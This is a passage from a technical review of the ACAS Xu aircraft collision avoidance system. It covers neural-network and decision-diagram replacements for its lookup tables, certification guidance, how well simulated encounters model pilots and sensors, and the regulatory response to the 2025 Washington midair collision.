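Network A starts its turns a second late, but it gets the next state right and holds the correct turn from then on. A drone flying at 200 ft per second that makes a strong turn for 19 seconds instead of 20 moves about 1,740 ft sideways instead of 1,910 ft, which is usually still enough. Network B turns the wrong way when an intruder is close ahead. The next advisory may not correct this, because the table avoids reversals and, once the previous advisory is a right turn, the table itself favours further right turns. Network B therefore adds fifty times as many NMACs as Network A, with a tenth as many errors. For comparison, the updated ACAS Xu table had about 147 NMACs per million encounters in the 2018 simulations.

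The grid makes agreement rates harder to interpret. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) lists the grid points of HorizontalCAS, the simplified public system for turns. Ten of the 32 distances are 500 ft or less. When τ is zero, aircraft that close together are already in an NMAC, and no advisory can prevent it. These states make up almost a third of those counted in the agreement rate for τ = 0.

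Errors may also be common where they matter little. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, de Grancey and colleagues found that the table's scores for different advisories are almost equal at very short distances. At those distances, a network can easily choose a different advisory that is nearly as good.

The two measures diverged for the ACAS sXu networks trained by Irfan and colleagues, which gave a different advisory from their lookup table in 5.6% of states. The researchers then calculated every position that the aircraft could reach under the networks and under the lookup table, with the ownship at 186 ft per second and the intruder at 142. In one set of calculations, the aircraft started far apart at the same altitude, and both could deviate slightly from their expected turn rates. The table below lists the smallest separation that the method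 could guarantee.

| Largest turn-rate deviation | Original table | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0° per second | 2,756 ft | 2,601 ft |
| 0.1° per second | 1,789 ft | 2,545 ft |
| 0.3° per second | 541 ft | 993 ft |
| 0.5° per second | 460 ft | 820 ft |

With perfect turns, the table has a slightly larger guaranteed minimum separation, but with any deviation the networks have the larger one. At a deviation of 0.5° per second, the method could rule out an NMAC for the networks but not for the table. These results show that a network can disagree with its table in millions of states without having a worse guarantee. They do not prove that the networks keep aircraft farther apart in real flight, because the guarantees are lower limits from an approximate calculation.

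For the same reason, the 57–70% agreement on turns is not evidence that the public networks are less safe than the current table, but it is a good reason to simulate them again.

### Safety Nets

Researchers have tried to remove the network's errors altogether so that they can replace the table without arguing about the effect of each error. A Safety Net keeps the table's entries wherever the network is wrong or nobody has proved it right, and uses the network everywhere else.

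Damour and colleagues published the original design. They divide the state space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. A verification program works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside each box. The box passes if the table gives each of those advisories at one or more corners. For example, if the table gives weak left at some corners and strong left at the rest, the network may give either advisory anywhere inside the box, but the box fails if the network could give a right turn. The system stores the table's entries for every box that fails. In flight, it first checks whether the current state lies in a stored box and runs the network only if it does not.

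The researchers tried this with τ fixed at zero, the ownship at 438 ft per second and the intruder at 414, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate program cleared most of them in about 15 minutes, but exact programs took two to three days for the rest. Covering all combinations of speeds would multiply the number of boxes by 121.

Christensen and colleagues report that their two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases, with stored boxes of only 162 kB and 39 kB. They give the networks' sizes as 122 MB and 218 MB, which is hard to explain because Boniol and colleagues calculate 53 kB for a network with six layers of 50 units, and 45 of those would need about 2.4 MB. Estimates of the stored part also differ widely. Boniol and colleagues cite a 2023 thesis for a total of about 65 MB with one variable fixed. At that size, Safety Nets for all five tables would need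 at least 325 MB, which exceeds the 120 MB target.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published their study in August 2026, with the first public code for a Safety Net. They used HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS, whose tables are public. They ran each network on every state in its grid and stored a correction for every error. The last row of this table is calculated from the number of states, for comparison.

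| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States in the grid | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Storing every advisory in one byte, with no network | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both Safety Nets are larger than a plain list of the advisories they reproduce. The VerticalCAS networks make about 800,000 errors, and each correction takes 280 bytes on average because the program stores the full state in a search structure. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB. But a plain list could also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because each entry is one of only nine advisories and fits in half a byte.

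The study reports size reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS, but it compares these small systems with the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS X table. Compared with the two systems' own score tables, at four bytes per score, the reductions are about ninefold for HorizontalCAS and sixfold for VerticalCAS. Christensen and colleagues warn that their sizes do not predict those of a production system. In HorizontalCAS both aircraft fly at one fixed speed, while the ACAS Xu standard covers 0 to 600 knots.

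A Safety Net might still save memory on a much larger table, because a network does not have to grow in proportion to the number of states, although the number of corrections does at a given error rate. A set of networks that were wrong on 2% of the 449 million ACAS Xu states would need 9 million corrections, which would take 2.5 GB at 280 bytes each.

In the study, networks trained only to pick the best advisory needed at least ten times fewer corrections, at the median, than networks trained to reproduce all the scores. This result may help with any future network. The study's final Safety Nets use advisory-only training, so they no longer contain the scores.

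### Agreement at grid points and between them

The proof by Damour and colleagues covers every state inside the boxes they analysed, including those between grid points. Christensen and colleagues check only the grid points, so their guarantee holds in flight only if the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point before it consults the network or the corrections.

Without the rounding, a network could be right at every grid point and still give a different advisory between them. To measure how often this might happen, Irfan and colleagues grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes, left out the borders between different advisories, and checked about 1% of the boxes for 45 networks. The median network was certain to give the right advisory throughout 99.66% of the volume they checked, but the worst network was certain to do so in only 67.03%.

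Julian et al. and Boniol et al. both describe an ACAS Xu table that uses the nearest grid point, so rounding reproduces the table's behaviour. Christensen et al. say the original tables interpolate between grid points, and so describe the rounding as a departure from them.

### Binary decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues replaced the networks with a binary decision diagram, which makes no errors at the grid points. The diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. Unlike in an ordinary decision tree, branches that would continue in the same way share one copy of the remaining questions.

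The researchers number the values of each variable and write each number in binary, which takes 30 bits for the six variables other than the previous advisory. Each question in a diagram is about one bit. If every state in the far half of the distance range had the same advisory, one question about distance would give the advisory for millions of table entries. The diagram for states whose previous advisory was a strong right turn covers 90 million states with about 480,000 questions.

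The diagrams are kept small by the order of the questions and the way the grid points are numbered. With the bits in the order of the original table, the same diagram needed about 900,000 questions, and an automatic search for a better order removed almost half of them. In ordinary binary, neighbouring grid points can differ in every bit, as 3 (011) and 4 (100) do. Boniol and colleagues instead use Gray code, in which neighbours always differ in exactly one bit (3 is 010 and 4 is 110), so states that are close together in the air tend to share questions.

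The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each and about 12 MB together, a tenth of the 120 MB target. The tables take up 944 MB each, mostly for scores, which the diagrams leave out. Boniol and colleagues estimate that the advisories alone would need about 94 MB per table, so the diagrams themselves shrink the advisories about fortyfold. The networks are smaller still, at about 0.5 MB per table.

The diagrams are also fast, because reading one takes at most 30 questions for each advisory that the program tests. These are times for one decision, in microseconds:

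| Computer | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest | Network, longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 0.45 | 2,640 | 3,010 |
| BeagleBone Green | 7.4 | 5,786 | 16,358 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 2.9 | 1,064 | 5,267 |
| RISC-V board | 5.4 | 404 | 4,574 |
| Kria KR260 | 3.1 | 188 | 1,400 |
| ZCU102, on a programmable chip | 1.4 | 2.2 | not tested |

A certified system has to meet its deadline every time, so the longest decision time matters more than the average. On ordinary processors, the longest times were far above the averages, probably because the operating system interrupted the program. On the programmable chip, no decision took more than 2.2 microseconds, but the diagram filled over 70% of the chip's memory blocks.

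Because the diagrams match the tables exactly, analysts can use them to check the tables. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties from *Reluplex*. The tables satisfied six for every previous advisory to which they apply and violated the other four for at least two previous advisories. A violation in a network is therefore not always a compression error. The network's violation of property 8 does seem to be one, since the table satisfies that property. The results for property 2 are harder to interpret because it concerns the worst score, and the diagrams do not contain scores.

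These checks cover one advisory at a time. Nobody has yet published a search of the exact tables for whole flights that end in an NMAC, like the one Bak and Tran ran on the networks. The diagrams could make such a search easier.

### What is lost without the scores

Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot handle several intruders, because ACAS Xu combines the scores for each intruder before it chooses an advisory. They write that the diagrams support encounters with one intruder, but this is true only if the system knows the intruder's position exactly.

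With noisy sensors, ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible states, even for a single intruder. In the earlier example, this averaging produced a climb advisory, although the more likely state, at 55%, needed no advisory. A system that stored only the best advisory for each state could at most take a weighted vote, which "no advisory" would win by 55 to 45.

The online costs have the same problem. They adjust scores, so they have no effect on a system that stores only the best-scoring advisory. Designers could build some of these adjustments into the stored advisories, but they would have to rebuild the diagrams after every change.

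Boniol and colleagues say that adding the lowest cost for each state to a diagram would take about 15 more bits and make the diagram much larger. The final Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues don't provide scores either. The original design can use networks that estimate scores, but its proof covers only which advisory ranks first.

### What regulators ask for

Existing standards for aviation software assume that engineers write down a program's requirements and trace each part of the code to one of them. Engineers cannot trace a network's weights this way. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted machine learning into the conventional process only for selected applications, up to the third-strictest of five assurance levels.

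A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, an engineering standards body, is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) uses ACAS Xu to work out how a developer might show compliance through an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence.

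The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its own guidance in 2024. Christensen and colleagues consider three of its objectives especially relevant:

- **LM-04** asks for a measurable limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than in training.
- **LM-10** asks developers to verify the trained network against its requirements.
- **IMP-11** asks for the same verification of the version that will run on the aircraft.

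A draft third issue from June 2026 renumbers the objectives, but by their account it keeps these demands.

LM-04 is the hardest of the three objectives for most networks, because statistical limits on errors with new inputs are usually too loose to be useful. A Safety Net with rounded inputs avoids this problem because it can receive only a finite number of inputs, and its developers have checked them all. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies all three objectives, however poor the network is. Their argument works if the table is the complete requirement. The table must also be current, because a perfect copy of an outdated table would fail. A binary decision diagram has no learned components, so a developer could presumably certify it as ordinary software, although the generated program has about 1.5 million lines.

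Pagetti (2023), in slides for an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, defines the intended function of ACAS Xu as keeping the intruder out of a protected zone around the ownship. The table is only a means to that end, and the evidence that it works comes largely from simulated encounters. That evidence applies to a replacement only if the complete system still gives the same advisories with noisy sensors, online costs and multiple intruders.

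None of these studies reports NMAC rates. Boniol and colleagues ran 10 million random states, but only to time the programs. Christensen and colleagues simulated no encounters. Damour and colleagues describe simulator tests comparing their design with the table but report no NMAC or alert rates. The published NMAC rates for ACAS Xu networks therefore still come from the simulations reported in 2016 and 2018, which used older tables.

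## How well simulated encounters represent real flying

The published NMAC rates come from simulations that combine models of the encounter, the sensors and the pilot. Simulating more encounters reduces the random error in a rate, but not the error caused by inaccurate models. Researchers have worked mostly on the encounter models, although studies of pilots and sensors suggest that pilot behaviour can matter more.

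### Crews that do not follow advisories

The standard simulated pilot always follows advisories, responding five seconds after the first and two and a half seconds after each later one. Some studies instead let the pilot ignore advisories with the same probability in every encounter. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss tested whether a fixed probability gives the right collision risk.

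The researchers used data from 22 US radars, most of them near large airports, which had recorded more than 700,000 encounters with TCAS advisories since 2008. They kept 80,955 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend and no reversal followed. The radars detected each aircraft only about every 4.6 seconds, too rarely to measure reaction times, so the researchers recorded only whether the crew complied. They counted a crew as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 ft per minute in the ordered direction within 15 seconds, although the advised rate is 1,500 ft per minute.

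| Situation | Crews that complied |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 56% |
| Outside parallel approaches | 62% |
| On a parallel approach | 45% |
| Advisory opposite to the current climb or descent | 29% |
| Opposite advisory, outside parallel approaches | 47% |
| Opposite advisory, on a parallel approach | 7% |

Even 56% probably overstates how many crews reacted, because an aircraft already descending at 700 ft per minute when it receives a descend advisory passes the 400 ft test without any action by the crew. Many of these crews could probably see the other aircraft, so low compliance is not always dangerous.

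Londner and Moss used a Bayesian network to find which features of an encounter predict compliance. The five features were whether the advisory opposes the aircraft's current vertical motion, whether the aircraft are on parallel approaches, whether the advisory is a climb or a descend, the horizontal distance, and the vertical rate. They built a lookup table of compliance probabilities from the result and used it in almost four million simulated encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's radar-based model. They analysed only the encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory, which made up about 20% of the weighted total but 88% of the NMAC risk without TCAS.

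The average compliance probability in these encounters was 66%. The researchers therefore compared the lookup table with a fixed compliance probability of 66% for every encounter. The risk ratio was 21% higher with the lookup table when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did.

The same average gives different risks because compliance matters more in some encounters than in others. If n is the NMAC probability when the crew ignores the advisory, b the reduction when the crew complies, and r the probability of complying, then

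P(NMAC) = the average of n − r × b over all encounters

Here is an invented example with two equally common kinds of encounter:

| | Dangerous encounter | Milder encounter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability if the crew ignores the advisory | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Reduction if the crew complies | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Compliance that varies by encounter | 50% | 82% | 66% |
| NMAC probability with varying compliance | 0.50 | 0.136 | 0.318 |
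| NMAC probability with 66% compliance everywhere | 0.372 | 0.168 | 0.270 |

The fixed model underestimates the risk because it assumes too much compliance in the dangerous encounters, where compliance would help most. If crews complied more often in those encounters, the model would overestimate the risk.

The simulated encounters showed lower compliance where the benefit was greatest, but this may be partly a result of combining simulated and recorded data. The simulated encounters with the largest benefits were mostly head-on meetings in level flight. The recorded encounters with the same five features included aircraft on parallel courses, whose crews could often see each other and safely ignore the advisory. Crews that met head-on might comply more often, in which case the true error would be smaller than 21%.

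An error of this size would still matter when comparing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reports that ACAS Xa reduced the NMAC probability by about 20% compared with TCAS in the simulations used for earlier TCAS studies. Changing the pilot model while keeping average compliance the same changed the TCAS risk ratio by about as much. The two figures come from different sets of encounters, but they show that a pilot model can affect the result as much as a new generation of collision avoidance logic. Londner and Moss add that a simple pilot model can favour the wrong system if one system tends to issue its most important advisories in situations where crews rarely comply.

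### Sensor errors that change the advisory

Many official safety studies simulate each encounter once, with perfect sensors, and account for altimeter errors afterwards. They take the vertical distance at closest approach, add a random error, and calculate the probability that the result is below 100 ft. This saves a lot of computing, but it assumes that the altimeter error would not have changed any advisory.

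In *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*, Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020) describe a simulator that does not need this assumption. They developed it for Eurocontrol as an agent-based model, in which each sensor, collision avoidance system and pilot is a separate module that reacts to the others. An altimeter, for example, has a constant error drawn at the start of the encounter and a smaller error that changes every second. The simulator runs the same encounter many times with different errors and pilot responses.

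Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, gives an example in which two descending aircraft both carry ACAS Xa, but only one pilot follows its advisories. With perfect sensors, the system advises that pilot to keep descending, then reverses to a climb five seconds later, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart. With sensor errors, the system sometimes advises a faster descent instead of the climb, and the encounter ends in an NMAC. The conventional method would almost never predict this, because the combined altimeter error has a standard deviation of about 76 ft, and reducing 1,376 ft to less than 100 ft would take an error of almost 17 standard deviations.

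Stroeve measured the effect by simulating four sets of 50,000 encounters. In every encounter, both aircraft carried the same system and would have had an NMAC without it. The table shows how much higher the NMAC probability was when the altimeter errors were part of the simulation rather than added afterwards.

| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Turns | 5.6% | 63% |
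| Changes of vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Turns and changes of vertical rate | 5.8% | 10% |

The conventional method underestimated the risk in three of the four sets, and by more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that added altimeter errors afterwards. The repeated rounds of tuning make that plausible, but the percentages alone are not enough to confirm it. ACAS Xa had a much lower NMAC rate than TCAS in encounters with turns, so the 63% increase may represent few additional NMACs.

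In most of Stroeve's sets, pilot behaviour added more NMACs than either sensor errors or the difficulty of the flight paths, and its effect was much larger than the difference between TCAS and ACAS Xa. Stroeve tried three pilot models, all with random delays and accelerations. One decides once per encounter whether to obey, another decides again at each new advisory, and the third always obeys.

Responding late to an advisory can be worse than ignoring it. In one ACAS Xa encounter, the aircraft passed 450 ft apart when one pilot ignored every advisory. In another run of the same encounter, that pilot responded late to an order to level off, just as the system changed it to a descent. The other aircraft had begun to climb by then, and the two had an NMAC. This failure cannot appear in a safety study that models only pilots who follow advisories promptly and pilots who ignore them.

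These four sets do not estimate the risk in real traffic, because Stroeve did not weight the encounters by how often they occur, but they show which parts of a simulation need the most care. Stroeve argues that regulators should test a new system with models that its designers did not use for tuning, including pilot, sensor and traffic models. Stroeve and colleagues found little information about the noise and pilot models in the validation report for ACAS Xa, so outsiders cannot easily judge how independent that test was.

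### Airports and drones

Parallel approaches made up 32% of the encounters with these advisories that Londner and Moss recorded. The radar-based model in their simulations contains no parallel approaches, because its developers removed them from the data. Estimating alert rates near runways, where aircraft often fly close together on purpose, requires Lincoln Laboratory's later models of airport approaches.

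There were too few recorded drone encounters to fit a model, and Stroeve notes that the developers of ACAS Xu used encounter models of crewed aircraft instead. A drone surveying a field in parallel lines flies differently from a light aircraft on its way to another airport, so the two will probably meet other traffic at different angles and speeds. The laboratory's later drone models address this gap, but the network tests of 2016 and 2018 were run before there was a long record of drone traffic.

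ACAS Xu is a detect-and-avoid system, so it also helps the remote pilot stay well clear of other aircraft before a collision threatens, by displaying headings to avoid. These tests did not cover that function. Tests of it measure how often aircraft fail to stay well clear, how much extra distance they fly, and how many NMACs occur.

Stroeve simulated two drones flying at 110 knots on crossing courses. Only one carried ACAS Xu, and its remote pilot turned back towards the planned route whenever the guidance allowed. When the courses crossed at 90° and the pilot reacted after 12 seconds, the drone swung left and right three times before it passed 2 km in front of the other, and it flew an extra 5.1 km. When the courses crossed at 45°, it never got past. The drones continued side by side while the one with ACAS Xu kept turning away and back, which computer scientists call livelock. Faster responses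 did not solve the problem, but a higher speed did.

The livelock in that run was not an NMAC, because the drones stayed at least 1.4 km apart, but livelock could use up a drone's fuel or push the drone into other traffic. Stroeve simulated ten minutes, and a standard encounter of about a minute would have ended too early to show it.

According to Stroeve, ACAS Xu calculates its well-clear guidance from the same cost tables as its collision avoidance advisories. A network that replaced the horizontal table might therefore change the guidance, and a replacement without scores might be unable to produce guidance. None of the measures in the published network tests would reveal such a change.

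### Replaying the Washington collision

After the collision near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, Lincoln Laboratory simulated how other equipment would have performed. The airliner's TCAS had warned its crew about the helicopter 19 seconds before the collision but could not order a manoeuvre. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that TCAS blocks all resolution advisories below 1,100 ft above the ground when the aircraft is climbing and below 900 ft when it is descending. ACAS Xa has the same limits, so it would not have ordered a manoeuvre either, but its traffic alert would have come eight seconds earlier.

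The laboratory used radar tracks, which update every 4.7 seconds, or a more accurate reconstruction with one position per second. For each combination of equipment, it ran 100 or more simulations with different surveillance errors. The simulated pilots did nothing in response to traffic alerts but obeyed every resolution advisory, after five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later one. The NTSB reports these reductions in NMAC risk:

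| Airliner | Helicopter | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, advisories allowed down to 300 ft | No system | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, advisories allowed down to 300 ft | No system | More than 90% |
| TCAS with its present limits | ACAS Xr | More than 50% |

ACAS Xr was still a draft. It stops issuing advisories below 200 ft, so it could not alert in some runs. The laboratory expected a much larger benefit if the limit were lowered to 100 ft.

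A hundred runs are enough to detect differences this large. The real aircraft collided, so without an advisory almost every run should end in an NMAC. If 10 of 100 runs still ended in one with ACAS Xa, the standard error would be about 3 runs. The results are therefore good evidence that lower limits could have helped in this accident, provided the crew obeyed the advisories.

That assumption is optimistic. Near the ground, ACAS Xa blocks descend advisories, so a landing crew would normally be told to climb. In the data from Londner and Moss, only 47% of crews complied with advisories that opposed their current vertical motion, even outside parallel approaches. If an advisory prevents 90% of NMACs when every crew complies, it prevents about 42% when only 47% do. Crews that knew a collision was imminent would probably comply more often, but these crews would have had only a few seconds to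 decide.

### Why one accident does not give a risk ratio

The 90% reduction comes from simulations of a single encounter, which investigators chose because it had ended in a collision. The simulations varied only the surveillance errors, not how the two aircraft flew before an advisory. A risk ratio for US airspace covers many kinds of encounter, weighted by how often each occurs, so the 90% reduction does not mean that the risk ratio is 10%.

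The two figures can be very different, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 NMACs would occur in some period with the present limits, and 50 of them resemble the Washington encounter. If lower limits prevent 90% of those 50, or 45 NMACs, but advisories near the ground induce 10 new ones, the total falls by 35, or 3.5%.

The Washington simulations include no encounters in which the aircraft would have passed safely, so they cannot show any of those 10 induced NMACs. They also cannot give an alert rate, because every alert in a replay of a collision is justified.

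The accident also shows how quickly an encounter model can become outdated. The Air Current reports that the helicopter's route came as close as 75 ft vertically to the airliner's path, so two crews could have followed the published routes and still been within the 100 ft vertical limit that helps define an NMAC. The FAA has since stopped letting pilots keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by sight in most controlled airspace. A model fitted to traffic from before the accident would contain encounters that should now be rarer.

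### Nuisance alerts near the ground

The present limits exist to reduce nuisance alerts. An unnecessary climb just before landing means a second approach in busy airspace. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X alerted more often than TCAS on parallel approaches.

To estimate the number of nuisance alerts, analysts would need to simulate a large sample of ordinary airport traffic under both the present and the proposed limits. Studies with pilots could then show how crews react. NASA has started with the pilot studies. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026) describes five online sessions with 12 airline and business jet pilots. Each session lasted about four hours and covered 11 illustrated scenarios. The proposed limits were 500 ft on approach, down from 900 ft, and 400 ft on departure, down from 1,100 ft.

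All 12 pilots wanted different limits from those of TCAS and said they would have followed the advisories they saw. Seven of the 11 who suggested an altitude for approaches chose 500 ft. The pilots rated workload on approach 7% to 8% higher with the proposed limits but did not consider this a major concern. They worried most that more nuisance alerts would make crews trust the system less, which they said would be "a disaster".

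The study shows that pilots are open to lower limits, but not whether they would accept nuisance alerts, because every scenario contained a real threat. Rorie and Sadler also note that the pilots knew the study was a response to the Washington accident, that the sample was not necessarily representative, and that the storyboard scenarios did not run the ACAS Xa logic. The answers about compliance describe what pilots expect to do, and radar data show that actual compliance was far below 100%.

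### Decisions since the accident

In a February 2026 letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) recommended evaluating lower limits for ACAS Xa. If the evaluation finds them safe, the board wants aircraft that must now carry TCAS to receive a version of ACAS X with the new limits. It also recommended ACAS X for new and existing aircraft whatever the outcome. For all helicopters and other rotorcraft in the airspace around the busiest airports, it recommended ACAS Xr once its standard is ready.

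The standards committee had already started work. The minutes from RTCA (2025) record a plan for an internal report on lowering the limits while keeping nuisance alerts at an acceptable rate. The agenda for RTCA's *114th Meeting* (2026), held on 30 July, includes a motion to send the report to the committee that oversees its programme. According to The Air Current, the FAA told the NTSB in May that it would update the standards and might revise the altitudes, but it did not commit to requiring ACAS X before the standards work is complete.

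Congress has moved in the same direction. In April 2026 the House passed a bill that, according to a summary from its Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026), would have given the FAA 180 days to evaluate the limits, including the risk of false alerts. Negotiators then combined it with a Senate bill. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that they announced an agreement on 7 December. The agreement directs the FAA to plan further development of ACAS X, including better protection at low altitude. It would also require most aircraft in busy airspace to receive other aircraft's position broadcasts by the end of 2031.

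When Walsh reported the agreed text, both chambers still had to vote on it. The limits of 900 and 1,100 ft therefore remain in force, and nobody has published an estimate of how many nuisance alerts lower limits would cause.

### What cancels when a network and its table fly the same encounters

Julian and colleagues tested each network and its table with the same encounter, sensor and pilot models, so some modelling errors cancel when the two are compared. For example, if real encounters are twice as frequent as the model assumes, both NMAC rates per flight hour double and their ratio stays the same.

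Errors do not cancel when they concern encounters in which the two systems behave differently. Suppose that a network is safer than its table against intruders that fly straight but less safe against intruders that turn:

| | Table, NMACs per million | Network, NMACs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Straight intruders | 100 | 80 |
| Turning intruders | 400 | 500 |
| Model traffic, 10% turning | 130 | 122 |
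| Real traffic, 30% turning | 190 | 206 |

In this invented example, the network has 6% fewer NMACs than the table in the simulation and 8% more in real traffic. Flying both systems through the same encounters removes much of the random error but does not prevent this reversal.

The final array of 45 networks had 1.4% fewer NMACs than its table, so a small change in the mix of encounters could leave the table with fewer. Even the single large network's 18% advantage could disappear if it came mainly from encounters that are rarer in real flying than in the simulation. The papers do not break down the NMACs by type of encounter, so readers cannot tell how likely this is.

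The pilot model can hide a difference as well as reverse it. The first array had about 185 NMACs per million encounters and its table about 147. If 3,000 encounters per million would end in an NMAC without a system, and remote pilots ignored the advisories in a random 40% of encounters, the rates would rise to about 1,311 and 1,288. The first array's 25% disadvantage would shrink to less than 2% with the same networks, because their errors would matter less when pilots ignored so many advisories. Differences between a network and its table are therefore easier to find in a test with automatic responses, although a test with realistic pilots gives a better estimate of the risk in service.

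The final array reversed its advisories in 16% more encounters than the table did, and realistic response times could also make this difference more important. A drone that obeys immediately may lose little time in a reversal, but Stroeve's example with the slow pilot shows how a late response and a reversal can combine to cause an NMAC. Measuring how often this happens would require new simulations with varied delays.

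An exact copy of the table avoids most of these doubts. A replacement that gives the same scores as the table in every state will behave identically with any traffic, sensors or pilots, so comparing the two requires no encounter model. The binary decision diagrams come close, but they lack the scores that ACAS Xu needs when the sensors are noisy. Even an exact copy would keep any weaknesses that the table acquired from tuning on unrealistic simulations.

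Researchers could learn a lot about an approximate network from the encounters they have already simulated. If they published the NMAC counts of the network and its table for each combination of speeds, intruder manoeuvres and crossing angles, others could reweight the counts to match drone traffic, airport traffic or a newer encounter model. A network that matched its table in every combination would be a much safer replacement than one that matched it only on average.
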